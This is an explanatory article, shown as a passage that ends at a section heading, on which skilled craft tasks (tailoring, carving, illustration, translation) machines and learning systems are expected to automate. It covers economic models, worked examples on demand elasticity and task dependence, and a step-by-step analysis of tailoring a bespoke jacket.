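# Skilled craft work and learning machines: which tasks were expected to be automated first, and what has happened so far

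## What craft work is, how machines learn it, and what counts as displacement

Craft work is work whose quality depends on a practised person's hand, eye and judgement. The product can be an object, an image or a text, so the term covers cabinetmakers, tailors, stone carvers, machinists, illustrators and translators. Machines have taken over parts of such work since the eighteenth century, when spinning and weaving began to move from artisans' homes into mills. For most of that time, the machines followed instructions that people had written in advance. This is called programmed automation, and it includes power looms, computer-controlled machine tools and most industrial robots. A learning machine instead gets its behaviour from examples or from trial and error. Examples include robots that people train by demonstration and generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or designs on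 request.

Whether machines have displaced skilled workers, and which tasks they took over first, depends partly on how one defines skilled work and displacement.

### Work that can go wrong in the making

A tailor who makes suits to measure, a carver who cuts ornament in stone and an illustrator who draws for books use different materials and sell to different people, but all three can spoil the job at almost any moment. The tailor cannot undo a cut in the cloth, and the carver cannot put back a chip of stone. An illustrator working in ink has the same problem, though one working on a screen can undo a bad line.

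The furniture designer David Pye, who taught at the Royal College of Art in London, described the "workmanship of risk" in *The Nature and Art of Workmanship* (1968). In this kind of work, how well the piece turns out stays "continually at risk" until it is finished, and depends on the maker's judgement, dexterity and care. Meehan (2022) quotes this idea in *Craft in Modernity*, a study of what modern woodworkers have written about their trade. The woodworker Joshua Klein points out in *The Risk is to the Object Itself* that Pye meant risk to the piece, not to the maker's fingers.

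Pye's opposite term is the workmanship of certainty, in which the producer has settled the quality of the result before making a single saleable thing. Full automation is its pure form. Pye mainly illustrates the distinction by contrasting writing with a pen and printing with a press, and Klein also cites Pye's intermediate case, the typewriter. A typist can ruin a page in many ways, but "the N's will never look like U's". The distinction is therefore one of degree and depends on how far something other than the worker guides the operation. For example, a chalk line on the cloth guides the tailor's shears a little, while a steel die that stamps out jacket fronts guides the cut completely.

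Almost all real work mixes Pye's workmanship of risk and workmanship of certainty. Handcraft has used templates and jigs since ancient times, and a factory needs someone to set up and calibrate its machines, which is workmanship of risk. Mortise & Tenon's *There is Much More in Workmanship than Not Spoiling the Job* quotes Pye's test for any given operation: "Is the result predetermined and unalterable once production begins?"

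On this account, craft need not be handmade or good, though both are common ideas about it. Shiner (2010), in *Between Art and Design*, notes that most craftspeople have always used the best tools they could get, including digital ones, and that the resulting ambiguity led Pye to avoid the words "hand" and "craft". A stone sculptors' *Book Review* (2009) of Pye notes that carving involves risk whether the tool is a simple hammer or a complex milling machine. Pye thought that the workmanship of risk could produce things of the worst quality imaginable, and that factories could make excellent ones. But Pye claimed that risky work gives a variety of surface and shape that regulated production does not.

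Illustration is less obviously a craft than tailoring. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood, in *The Meaning of Craft*, distinguished craft from art by defining it as the power to produce a preconceived result by consciously controlled action. A carver copying a plaster model fits that definition, but an illustrator who discovers the picture while drawing it fits only partly or not at all. Most illustrators, however, work to a client's brief that sets the size, subject and deadline, and in that respect they are closer to the carver than to Collingwood's artist. Pye's criterion covers both carvers and illustrators, since a maker can have a complete plan and still botch the execution.

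Generative AI fits Pye's scheme badly. It is hard to class as workmanship of certainty, because someone who enters the same request twice will usually get two different pictures and cannot say beforehand which will suit the brief. The essay *Dream machine* (2026) calls it the ultimate workmanship of certainty because the numbers fixed in the model by training determine the probabilities of every outcome, but fixed probabilities do not guarantee a particular result. It is not workmanship of risk either, since nobody's dexterity is involved. Failure also matters less than it did, because the user can replace a bad picture in a few seconds.

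Makers themselves seem to care about the consequences of failure. *FabDreamer* (2026) describes a system that helps people turn an image into a layered physical object, and reports how six practitioners used it in their own fields. They accepted the AI taking the lead while errors were recoverable, but expected to lead themselves once errors used up material. Their distinction is close to Pye's, though it comes from only six people.

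### Where official statistics put craft workers

Major group 7 of the International Labour Organization's standard classification of occupations, which allows comparison between countries, is "craft and related trades workers". The classification does not sort workers by risk of automation. According to the definition reproduced by World Of Taxonomy, craft workers work by hand and with hand-powered and other tools, and their tasks require "an understanding of all stages of the production process". The group includes stone carvers, who are classed with the building trades, and tailors, who are in sub-major group 75 with woodworkers and food processors in the copy of the classification that the WHO publishes.

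The ISCO classifies illustrators as professionals (major group 2), not craft workers. Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Unit Group 2166 Graphic And Multimedia Designers* lists them among designers, and its *ISCO Unit Group 2651 Visual Artists* lists them with sculptors and cartoonists. The Australian Bureau of Statistics groups them with graphic and web designers. US statistics have a separate heading for arts and design occupations.

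A published total for "craft workers" therefore leaves out illustrators and translators. A stone cutter may count as a building tradesperson or a visual artist, depending on what the finished piece is for. Major group 8 consists of people who operate and monitor machinery, so if a clothing firm replaces tailors with machine operators, the number of people making clothes may hold steady while group 7 shrinks and group 8 grows. Replacing skilled workers with less skilled ones to make the same product is called deskilling. The famous cases come from nineteenth-century textile mills.

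### Four ways a machine comes to do a task

The oldest way to get a machine to do craft work is to write down the instructions. For a milling machine that carves stone, someone prepares a 3D model of the ornament and chooses the cutters, and software computes the path each cutter follows. This method requires a complete description of the result, a block fixed in a known position, and material that behaves as the programmer expected. If the stone has a hidden crack, the cutter runs into it unless someone foresaw cracks and programmed a response.

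Economists call a task routine if a person could do it by following explicit rules, however skilled that person is. Skilled work is often hard to reduce to rules because it depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people can exercise but cannot fully put into words. Pye used this to distinguish design from workmanship. In a line quoted by the design magazine Eye (2017), he defined design as what words and drawing can convey, for practical purposes, and workmanship as what they cannot. Programmed automation cannot copy a skill that nobody can write out, but it can sometimes change the process so that the skill is no longer needed.

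Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, does not require anyone to state the rules of a task. A person performs the task many times, for example by steering the robot's arms remotely, wearing sensors, or working in front of a camera. The recording pairs the sensor readings at each instant with what the person did next. Training then adjusts a model until it responds to similar readings with similar movements. A tailor who cannot explain how hard to pull the cloth can still demonstrate it, but the sensors must pick up the tension, which a camera alone may not do.

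This method needs, above all, good recordings in enough variety. The survey *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) lists generalisation (coping with situations unlike the recorded ones) and data efficiency among the field's open problems. Progress in reducing the amount of data needed has been quick. *HOST* (2026) presents robots that acquire manipulation skills in seconds from a single human video, though such robots have presumably had a great deal of earlier training.

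*Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes two weaknesses inherent in learning from demonstrations. The first is covariate shift. A small error, perhaps a seam that wanders by a millimetre, puts the robot in a position the recordings don't cover, so its next movement is worse and the errors accumulate. The second is that the quality of the demonstrations limits the quality of the result, so a robot trained on an apprentice's seams will sew like an apprentice. It could still displace apprentices, since it can sew all night.

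To surpass the people it learns from, a machine needs a measure of success other than resemblance to them. Reinforcement learning provides one. The machine tries something, a scoring rule assigns a reward to the outcome, and training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. The method needs a score that captures the craft's goal, a very large number of attempts, and, for physical work, someone to reset everything between attempts. These requirements are hard to meet in a workshop. A gauge can measure whether a seam is straight and strong, but it is much harder to write a score for whether a jacket hangs well on a customer with one low shoulder. Every failed attempt at a carving uses up stone. Engineers often move the practice into computer simulation for this reason, but the simulation then has to reproduce how cloth folds or marble chips.

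The last way is to learn from large collections of finished works, which is how image generators and language models start their training. In the most common method for images, developers collect a huge number of captioned pictures, add random noise to them, and train a model to predict what noise to remove, given the caption. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture that fits a request. It never needs a record of how an illustrator moved a pen. Translations are a comparably good source of examples, because so many texts exist in more than one language.

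This method needs a huge number of works in digital form and a product that is itself digital. Illustration and translation meet both conditions, while a suit meets neither. A photograph of a suit holds no information about thread tension and very little about the order of sewing. A machine can therefore learn to propose a new carving from pictures of carvings, but it has to acquire the skill of cutting in some other way.

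Actual systems combine these routes. Developers train language models first on collected text, then on demonstrations of good answers, then with rewards. A stone workshop might take a design from generative AI and send it to a milling machine that follows a computed path. A learning machine would then have done part of the illustrator's kind of work, and a programmed machine would have done the carver's. The distinction matters because most of what is known about employment in manual trades after automation concerns programmed machines, and those findings do not necessarily apply to machines that learn.

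### Tasks, jobs and estimates of exposure

A task is one step of a job, such as cutting cloth or fitting a sleeve, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A bespoke tailor takes measurements, drafts a pattern, cuts the cloth, bastes the pieces together, fits them on the customer, sews, and presses, and also advises on cloth and sends out bills. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) adds that an occupation combines jobs with different mixtures of tasks. For example, one tailor may do only alterations.

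The tasks bundled into a job also change while the job's name stays the same. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), a report by the main scientific advisory body in the United States, gives the example of secretaries, who once took shorthand and filed papers and now do expense accounts and plan events. The report distinguishes automation, in which a machine takes over a task that workers used to do, from augmentation, in which a technology lets workers do better work or more of it. One machine can do both, as when an automatic cutter takes over a tailor's cutting and leaves more of the day for fittings.

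Forecasts use two measures that people easily mistake for predictions of job loss. An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or assist. A computerisation probability, from the economist Carl Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne in 2013, estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 how likely it is that an occupation could technically be automated within an unspecified number of years. Neither is an estimate of how many people will lose work, because that also depends on the other tasks in the job, the cost of the machine, and how customers respond.

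### Fewer hours per piece, more pieces sold

The customers matter because automating a task has two opposing effects on employment. Each piece takes fewer hours to make, which reduces the work available, but it also costs less, so people buy more, which adds work.

Suppose a workshop has five carvers, who each work 1,600 hours a year and together make 400 carvings, at 20 hours apiece. The customer brings the stone and pays £1,000, of which £800 is labour at £40 an hour and £200 covers rent and tools. The workshop then gets a machine that roughs out the shape and halves the labour to 10 hours. On the generous assumptions that the machine adds nothing to the other costs and the workshop passes on the whole saving, the price falls by 40 percent to £600.

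To keep all five carvers busy the workshop must now sell 800 carvings. Whether it will depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the elasticity, ε, is constant, sales change by the factor (new price ÷ old price) raised to the power −ε. The break-even value is the one that doubles sales when the price falls to 0.6 of what it was:

0.6^(−ε) = 2, so ε = ln 2 ÷ ln(1/0.6) = 0.693 ÷ 0.511 ≈ 1.36

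(Dividing the 100 percent rise by the 40 percent fall gives 2.5, but that shortcut only works for small changes.) The workshop's prospects at other elasticities look like this:

| Elasticity of demand | Carvings sold | Hours of carving | Full-time carvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 516 | 5,164 | 3.2 |
| 1.0 | 667 | 6,667 | 4.2 |
| 1.36 | 800 | 8,000 | 5.0 |
| 2.0 | 1,111 | 11,111 | 6.9 |

With an elasticity of exactly 1, customers spend as much on carvings as before, but almost one carver in five has no work. Part of the price pays for things other than labour, so the price falls by a smaller proportion than the labour hours do. For the same reason, the break-even elasticity in a case like this is always above 1, and it rises quickly as the machine gets more expensive. If the machine costs £200 per carving, the price drops only to £800, and the workshop needs an elasticity of about 3.1 to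 keep everyone.

This reasoning can mislead when applied to a whole trade. A workshop that cuts its price takes customers from its rivals, so its own sales may easily double while the total number of carvings sold hardly changes. Its carvers then keep their jobs while carvers elsewhere lose theirs.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who built the standard economic account of these forces, name three effects in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). The displacement effect is the shift of tasks from labour to machines, and it always reduces labour's share of the value produced. The productivity effect is the extra demand for labour in the remaining tasks once production gets cheaper. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks in which people do better than machines.

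In their model, production consists of tasks ranging from N − 1 to N, ordered so that people have a greater advantage over machines in the higher ones. Machines can do every task up to a point I. Automation raises I. Inventing new tasks raises N, which drops the oldest task from the range. In the simplest version, labour's share of value added is N − I. The wage bill is, by definition, value added times this share.

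The carving workshop follows this rule. Before the machine, value added was £400,000 and labour's share was 80 percent, so wages were £320,000. Afterwards labour's share is two thirds, because the carvers receive £400 of the £600 in value added per carving. The wage bill stays at £320,000 only if value added rises to £480,000, which takes 800 carvings.

Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude from this that the machines that reduce labour demand most may be mediocre ones, only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace, because they displace just as many people but hardly lower prices. If the roughing machine cost £380 per carving, it would still halve the carvers' hours, but the price would fall only from £1,000 to £980, which would bring in few extra sales. Using US industry data, they attribute slower employment growth over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, weaker creation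 of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

New tasks do appear in craft trades, such as scanning the plaster model, preparing the cutting paths and maintaining the machine. The economic model treats labour as a whole, so it cannot show whether the displaced carver gets that work.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), a computer simulation of a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for positions, also shows how much job losses depend on demand. With an elasticity of demand of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. With elasticities of 4 and 8, it rose by 0.7 and 0.3 points, and the 0.3-point rise was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI ended up with about a third of the work in every case. An elasticity of 1.5 would have saved every job in the carving workshop, so the threshold of 1.36 reflects that workshop's costs and does not apply generally. The simulation's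 results follow from its assumptions, and nobody has observed them in a real trade.

### The forms displacement takes

Displacement is the loss of work, hours, pay or openings for people in an occupation because machines take over its tasks. Dismissal is the most visible form but may not be the largest. In the low-elasticity run of the same simulation, 21.6 fewer people had work at the end, 13.0 because of reduced hiring and 8.6 because of layoffs. Firms dismissed about 22 people in each run, but most of them found work again.

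Entry decline is the shrinking of an occupation because fewer newcomers join it, while those already in it stay. It is easy to miss in a craft. A carving workshop that stops taking apprentices dismisses nobody, and its headcount falls only as the older carvers retire, perhaps ten or twenty years after the machine arrived. Surveys of carvers also miss the people who lose out, because they never became carvers.

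Workers' pay can fall even when their number does not. London's licensed taxi drivers spend years memorising the city's streets, and satellite navigation made that knowledge available to anyone with a phone. According to the National Academies, there are as many of these drivers as ever, but their earnings dropped by about 10 percent when the ride-hailing company Uber entered the market. That drop reflects both navigation and the many new competitors Uber brought. The effect of technology is easier to isolate in Yokohama, Japan, where an AI program that suggested routes to taxi drivers erased experts' advantage over novices. This made the experts' skill worth less without replacing any drivers.

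Working hours can also fall without showing up in occupational statistics, especially among the self-employed. An illustrator whose commissions drop from four a month to two is still counted as an illustrator.

The remaining form of displacement is a change in a worker's tasks. A tailor may end up feeding an automatic cutter, an illustrator may end up correcting generated pictures, and a translator may end up editing machine drafts at a lower rate per word. Some people prefer the new mix of tasks, particularly if the machine took over the dull ones, while others lose the part of the job they trained for. Neither outcome shows up in employment counts, and either shows up in pay data only if the rate of pay also changes.

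These losses count as displacement only if machines caused them, and crafts also shrink for other reasons. Demand for tailored suits falls when offices stop requiring them, and garment work moves to countries with lower wages. Any of these causes could reduce the number of tailors, so telling them apart requires knowing when and where the machines arrived.

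## Which features of a craft task are said to make it easy or hard to automate

Predictions about which craft tasks will be automated first usually start from how repetitive, precise and creative the tasks are. The common view is that machines will take the repetitive and exact work and leave people the creative work. This view developed around programmed automation and fits it fairly well, but it fits learning machines badly, particularly on creativity.

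### Repetition

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, by the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), set out the standard form of the argument about repetition. It concerns routine tasks, meaning those that explicit rules can cover. The first rule-following machine they describe is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions punched onto cards. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a silk portrait of Jacquard. The loom works quickly and exactly, but only if somebody has already worked out what it should do at every step.

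They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks, both manual and mental, and to make people more productive at solving problems and dealing with other people. They saw little effect either way on nonroutine manual work, such as cleaning or driving a truck. In their model, output is

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

where R is routine labour, C is the work done by computers, N is nonroutine labour, and β is the weight of nonroutine tasks. Because R and C simply add up, an employer will pay no more for a unit of routine labour than the same work costs by computer. As computers get cheaper, routine pay falls, nonroutine work becomes more valuable, and some workers move across to it.

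In this account, a task is routine if its steps can be written down, and repetition is only a sign of that. A carver who cuts the same leaf two hundred times is doing nonroutine work if they adjust to each block in ways that nobody can write down. The silk portrait was routine work for the loom even if it wove only one. Repetition still affects cost, since a program that takes a week to write is cheaper per piece over a thousand pieces than over one.

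To test the model, the three economists ranked 140 US industries by the share of routine tasks in their work in 1960, then compared this with their computer use in 1997. An industry whose routine share was 10 percentage points higher stood, on average, about 19 places higher on a 100-place scale of computer use. This is weak evidence about workshops, because the relationship explained only a tenth of the variation and the survey of computer use covered only desktop machines with a keyboard and monitor, which excluded computer-controlled milling machines. Over the whole economy, the average score for routine manual tasks fell by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale between 1970 and 1998, about half the fall for routine mental tasks.

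With learning machines, repetition also matters because it produces training data. In the 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes a colleague who describes recording hundreds of takes of a 10-to-30-second activity for learning from demonstration. The carver's two hundred leaves are useful for this because each one differs a little from the last.

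This changes which crafts count as repetitive, because a task can repeat even when each product is unique. A bespoke tailor never makes the same jacket twice, but sews two sleeves into each one and may do so thousands of times in a career.

### Precision in a fixed position and precision by touch

Autor and colleagues treated precision as a mark of routine work. They used ratings from the US government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, whose examiners had rated thousands of occupations. For routine manual tasks, they used the rating for finger dexterity, with examples such as attaching hands to watch faces and sewing fasteners and decorative trimmings onto articles. For routine mental tasks, they used the rating for work to precise limits, tolerances or standards.

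A decade later, Frey and Osborne treated dexterity in nearly the opposite way. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts that finger and manual dexterity were among the nine variables they used to predict automation, and that they counted both as obstacles to it. The earlier study had treated finger dexterity as a sign that a job was vulnerable.

Part of the conflict arises because the word covers two skills. One is accuracy to a set position in uniform material. If an aluminium block is clamped at a known point, a milling machine can return its cutter to the same place to within a few hundredths of a millimetre all day, which no one can do by hand. The other is accuracy by touch in material that varies. When a tailor sews in a sleeve, the edge of the sleeve is a little longer than the armhole, and the tailor has to work in the extra cloth without making it pucker or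 pull. The position of each stitch can't be set in advance, because it depends on how that particular cloth behaves under the fingers.

Producers can sometimes turn the second kind into the first. Autor and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon's 1960 remark that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. Brooks gives a recent example from warehouses, where soft shipping packages and the suction cups that lift them have developed together, so the robot doesn't need fingers. In tailoring, makers of cheaper jackets glue the stiffening into the chest, where a bespoke tailor stitches in a canvas by hand. Gluing removed the need for the stitcher's touch, so no machine had to learn it. The glued jacket is a different product, and whether it counts as a substitute depends on the buyer.

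Tasks that rely on touch remain hard to automate where the producer cannot or will not change the product. The demonstrations that Brooks describes include no force feedback from the wrists, no sense of touch and little control of individual fingers. Their precision of roughly one to three centimetres is good enough for folding towels but far too coarse for sewing a sleeve. *In good hands* (Billard, 2024), a *Science* article on robotic dexterity, disputes the belief that robots need only data and AI, because everyday handling demands constant adaptation to changing conditions. Brooks has a commercial stake, since his company builds wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why anyone will need them once humanoids arrive. His argument is also about general-purpose humanoids, and a clothing factory could instead buy a machine that only sews sleeves.

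### Polanyi's paradox and Moravec's paradox

Two older observations lie behind these disputes. The first is what economists now call Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote of tacit knowledge in 1966 that "We can know more than we can tell". Autor and colleagues used the idea to explain why some simple tasks, such as reading the handwriting on a cheque, were not routine.

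Learning from examples gets round the difficulty, as a 2018 research brief from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy points out. Translation shows how much this changed. Autor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Patrick Winston, who wrote in 1999 that idioms, metaphors and ungrammatical sentences derailed the language programs of the day. Language models now handle all three without having been given rules for idioms.

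Robots tend to be good at things that people find hard and bad at things that people find easy. Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* traces this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, to a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The usual explanation is that seeing, balancing and grasping feel effortless because our ancestors evolved these abilities over millions of years, whereas arithmetic is recent and we do it badly.

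Learning from examples removes Polanyi's obstacle only if the examples contain the skill. Translations do, but a finished jacket contains little of the skill used to make it. Crafts that make objects therefore still face a version of Polanyi's obstacle, because people can do more than anyone can record. The view that learning leaves Moravec's obstacle in place also needs qualifying.

Robots have partly overcome Moravec's obstacle. A wooden block can lie on one of six sides, while a towel can bunch up in countless ways, which made towels nearly impossible for programmed robots to handle. Robots trained on demonstrations can now fold them. Work that needs both fine accuracy and feel remains hard. Brooks argues that learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways of capturing and preparing those signals, and that robot demonstrations have nothing comparable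 for touch. If he is right, the barrier is a shortage of sensors, robot hands and recordings, and it could fall quickly once these are available.

### What makes a task suitable for machine learning

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published eight criteria in *Science* in 2017. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) sets them out in full, and the table applies them to a magazine illustration and to sewing in a sleeve by hand.

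| Criterion | Magazine illustration | Sewing in a sleeve |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Mostly: a brief goes in, a picture comes out | Poor: the input includes the feel of the cloth |
| Large digital collections of examples | Yes | Few, and almost none with touch |
| Clear goals and feedback | Partly: an editor can judge, a formula cannot | Partly: a pucker shows at once, a bad hang later |
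| No long reasoning from background knowledge | Mostly, for a single picture | Mostly |
| No need to explain the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Tolerance for error | High: discard it and try again | Moderate: the tailor can unpick stitches, but not for ever |
| Stable over time | Fairly: fashions shift | Yes |
| No specialised dexterity or mobility | Yes, on a screen | No |

The illustration meets nearly all the criteria. The sleeve falls short on dexterity and recordings, and the criteria do not specify how much weight these two should have relative to the others.

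Later researchers made opposite choices about whether a task's easy features can offset its hard ones. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Brynjolfsson's 2018 measure gives equal weight to 23 factors, so high marks on some can make up for a low mark on another. Occupations score only between 2.83 and 3.91 on its scale from 1 to 5. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which estimates how far reinforcement learning could teach AI each task, gives zero to any task that needs substantial physical embodiment, whatever its other features. Averaging can make sleeve work look easier to automate than it is, while the zero score treats it as out of reach, even though engineers do use reinforcement learning to train robots.

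Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, scored 18,156 tasks and found that most occupations include some tasks that suit machine learning, but few consist entirely of them. They also concluded that benefiting from machine learning usually requires redesigning jobs.

### Creativity and the cost of checking

In 2003 Autor and colleagues wrote that tasks demanding creativity "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization". Frey and Osborne also counted originality and knowledge of the arts as obstacles to automation. This reasoning was sound for programmed machines, because instructions precise enough to produce an original picture would already have to specify that picture.

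Generative AI avoids the problem because it needs no such instruction. It needs many examples, a user who can recognise a good result, and a task where failure does little harm. Illustration meets all three conditions. Autor and colleagues had themselves warned that a machine need not reproduce everything a person does in order to take over a task. Cash machines replaced much of a bank teller's work without making polite conversation. An image generator can likewise replace an illustrator on a job without reproducing the illustrator's thought process.

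Originality may still protect some work. According to Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's criteria, learning systems do best when new cases resemble the training examples, so an illustrator whose style is unlike anything in those examples should be harder to replace. But clients often want a competent picture in a familiar style, and occupational ratings of creativity do not distinguish that work from more original illustration.

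A newer argument is that AI does better on tasks where success is easy to verify. The computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, describes a similar result from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR's researchers asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the designs useful. The proposed cause is reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can score each attempt, as with code and mathematics.

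Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that this argument confuses being worse at something with improving slowly at it. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, because verifiability is a matter of degree and the usual training methods still work on those tasks, only more slowly. He concedes that AI may be improving more slowly than average at creative writing. Both sides agree that there is a gap but disagree about whether it is widening. Their evidence comes mainly from research, reasoning and writing, so little of it bears directly on tailors' work.

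For reinforcement learning, developers want a computer to be able to check the results of craft work, but a customer needs only a person who can check them. No program can reliably judge whether a picture suits a magazine article, but an art director can tell in a few seconds and ask for another. An open-ended task can therefore be hard to train a model for and still easy to automate, provided that a wrong answer does almost no harm.

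### Whether the machine takes the expert tasks or the simple ones

These arguments concern what machines can do, but the effect on workers also depends on which tasks remain in the job. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) begins with two American occupations that lost routine tasks to computers. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

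Their explanation is that computers took over the simple part of the accounting clerks' work, such as basic bookkeeping, and left the problem-solving. Fewer people could do what remained, and it paid better. Computers took over the expert part of the inventory clerks' work, such as checking prices and records, and left counting and stocking shelves. Almost anyone could do that, so more people entered the job and pay fell.

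The model assumes that workers can do every task up to their level of expertise and none above it, and that each worker must do all the tasks in the job that machines have not taken over. Suppose machines can do every expert task up to level 0.3, and an advance raises that to 0.5. A job whose hardest task is at 0.4 used to need a worker at that level and is now open to everybody. A job whose hardest task is at 0.8 still needs a worker at 0.8, but it becomes more demanding because the average level of its remaining expert tasks rises from 0.55 to 0.65.

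To test this across 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They counted a task as more expert if its description used words that are rare in ordinary English and belong to a recognisable field. Losing expert tasks went with lower relative pay and more employment, while losing simple tasks went with higher relative pay and less employment. The number of tasks had a separate effect, and occupations that lost more tasks than they gained tended to shrink.

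A growing headcount can therefore be bad news for craft workers. If an occupation fills up with less skilled people at lower pay, it has been deskilled, and its experienced members have been displaced in the sense that their wages have fallen. This depends on the model's assumption that customers respond strongly to price, with an elasticity above 1, and Autor and Thompson acknowledge that saturated demand might explain the accounting clerks just as well. The ladder is also a rough fit for crafts, since a superb hand stitcher may be unable to draft a pattern, and a pattern drafter may sew badly.

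### One hard task left over

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) examine how tasks depend on one another in *O-Ring Automation*. The title refers to Michael Kremer's 1993 theory of production, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this kind of production, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad step ruins the whole product. When a machine takes over one task, a worker with a fixed amount of time can spend more of it on the others.

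Suppose a tailor spends 60 hours on a jacket, 10 on each of six steps, and that the quality of a step rises in proportion to the time spent on it. Call the quality of ten hours' handwork 1. A machine that takes one step frees two extra hours for each of the other five, which multiplies their combined quality by 1.2^5, or about 2.5. The machine therefore improves the jacket even if its own work is only 40 percent as good as the tailor's. The next machine has to be better, and the requirement climbs steeply:

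| Steps already done by machine | Tailor's hours on each remaining step | Quality the next machine must reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 30 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 60 | 6.00 |

When only one step is left to automate, the tailor spends all 60 hours on it, and a machine would have to do it six times as well as the original handwork to be worth using. One difficult task can therefore keep a person in a job that machines have otherwise taken over. Exposure scores add up tasks as if they were independent, so an ordinary score would put this tailor at five sixths exposed. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another, and that workers' income can rise under partial automation.

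The calculation is too favorable to the tailor in one respect, because spending six times as long on a fitting doesn't make the jacket fit six times better. A sensible tailor would use the spare hours to serve more customers. Each jacket would then take much less of a tailor's time, and whether the trade keeps as many tailors would again depend on how many more jackets people buy.

### A bespoke jacket, step by step

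Tailoring a jacket can be divided into six steps: measuring, pattern drafting, cutting, hand stitching, fitting and finishing. Measuring includes noticing a stoop or a low shoulder. Drafting turns the measurements into a paper pattern. Hand stitching includes building up the chest and sewing in the sleeves. In practice, fitting interrupts the sewing, and the customer wears the half-made jacket while the tailor pins and marks it. Finishing covers buttonholes, buttons and the final pressing. The placings in this table are inferences from each theory's criteria, except for the sewing of trimmings, which Autor and colleagues' source gives as an example.

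| Step | Can someone write the rules? | Does it suit machine learning? | Is the result easy to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Partly: the tape yes, the posture no | Yes, from body scans | Yes: measure again |
| Pattern drafting | Mostly: drafting systems use formulas | Yes: measurements in, pattern out | Not until the fitting |
| Cutting | Yes: follow the line | Partly: someone must lay out the cloth | Yes: compare with the pattern |
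| Hand stitching | Yes by the dexterity rating, no by the definition | No: it needs touch | Partly: stitches show, tension does not |
| Fitting | No | No | No: tailor and customer may disagree |
| Finishing | Buttons yes, pressing less so | Poorly | Mostly |

Every column puts fitting last or close to it. The columns differ most on hand stitching. The ratings that Autor and colleagues used class it as routine manual work, which should be automated early. But it is nonroutine by their own definition, since no one can write rules for easing a particular cloth into a particular armhole, and Moravec's paradox implies that it should be automated very late. The definition seems a better guide than the ratings. Sewing a button onto a flat panel and sewing in a sleeve both take nimble fingers, but only the button goes in a place that can be specified beforehand.

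The theories also differ on drafting. It suits machine learning because patterns and measurements are digital or easy to digitize, and a formula already produces a nearly correct pattern. It looks harder under Kapoor and colleagues' distinction, because errors show only when the customer puts the jacket on, several steps later. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* treats such delayed feedback as slowing learning but not preventing it. The learning criteria matter little for cutting, where programmed machines already work, because a computer-controlled cutter needs no examples once it has a pattern and a flat piece of cloth.

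Autor and Thompson's model predicts what happens when a step is automated, but not the order in which steps will be automated. Suppose software drafts the pattern and a machine cuts the cloth. If drafting was the most expert task in the job, people with less training can now do the rest, so the number of tailors rises and their pay falls. If fitting was the most expert, the entry requirement stays the same and the tailor's pay should rise. The forecast depends on which task is harder, and tailors could disagree about that. Under Gans and Goldfarb's model, fitting would be the bottleneck in either case, and the tailor would spend more of the week on it.

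Both predictions assume that one person does all the remaining steps, which is true of a tailor working alone. Larger bespoke houses divide the work, typically between a cutter, who measures, drafts, cuts and fits, and coat makers and finishers, who sew. If a machine learned to stitch, the cutter would still do the fittings, but the coat maker would have no tasks left.

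## What forecasts and exposure scores say about craft occupations

Researchers forecast automation across a whole economy by turning ideas about tasks into one number per occupation. The best-known attempt, from 2013, ranked hand sewers, jewellers and cabinetmakers among the occupations machines could most easily take over, and designers and artists among the safest. Most scores published since 2022 nearly reverse that order. Generative AI explains part of the reversal, and the rest arises because the newer scores mostly measure what a chatbot can help with and leave out machines that cut, sew or carve.

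### From 70 judgements to 702 probabilities

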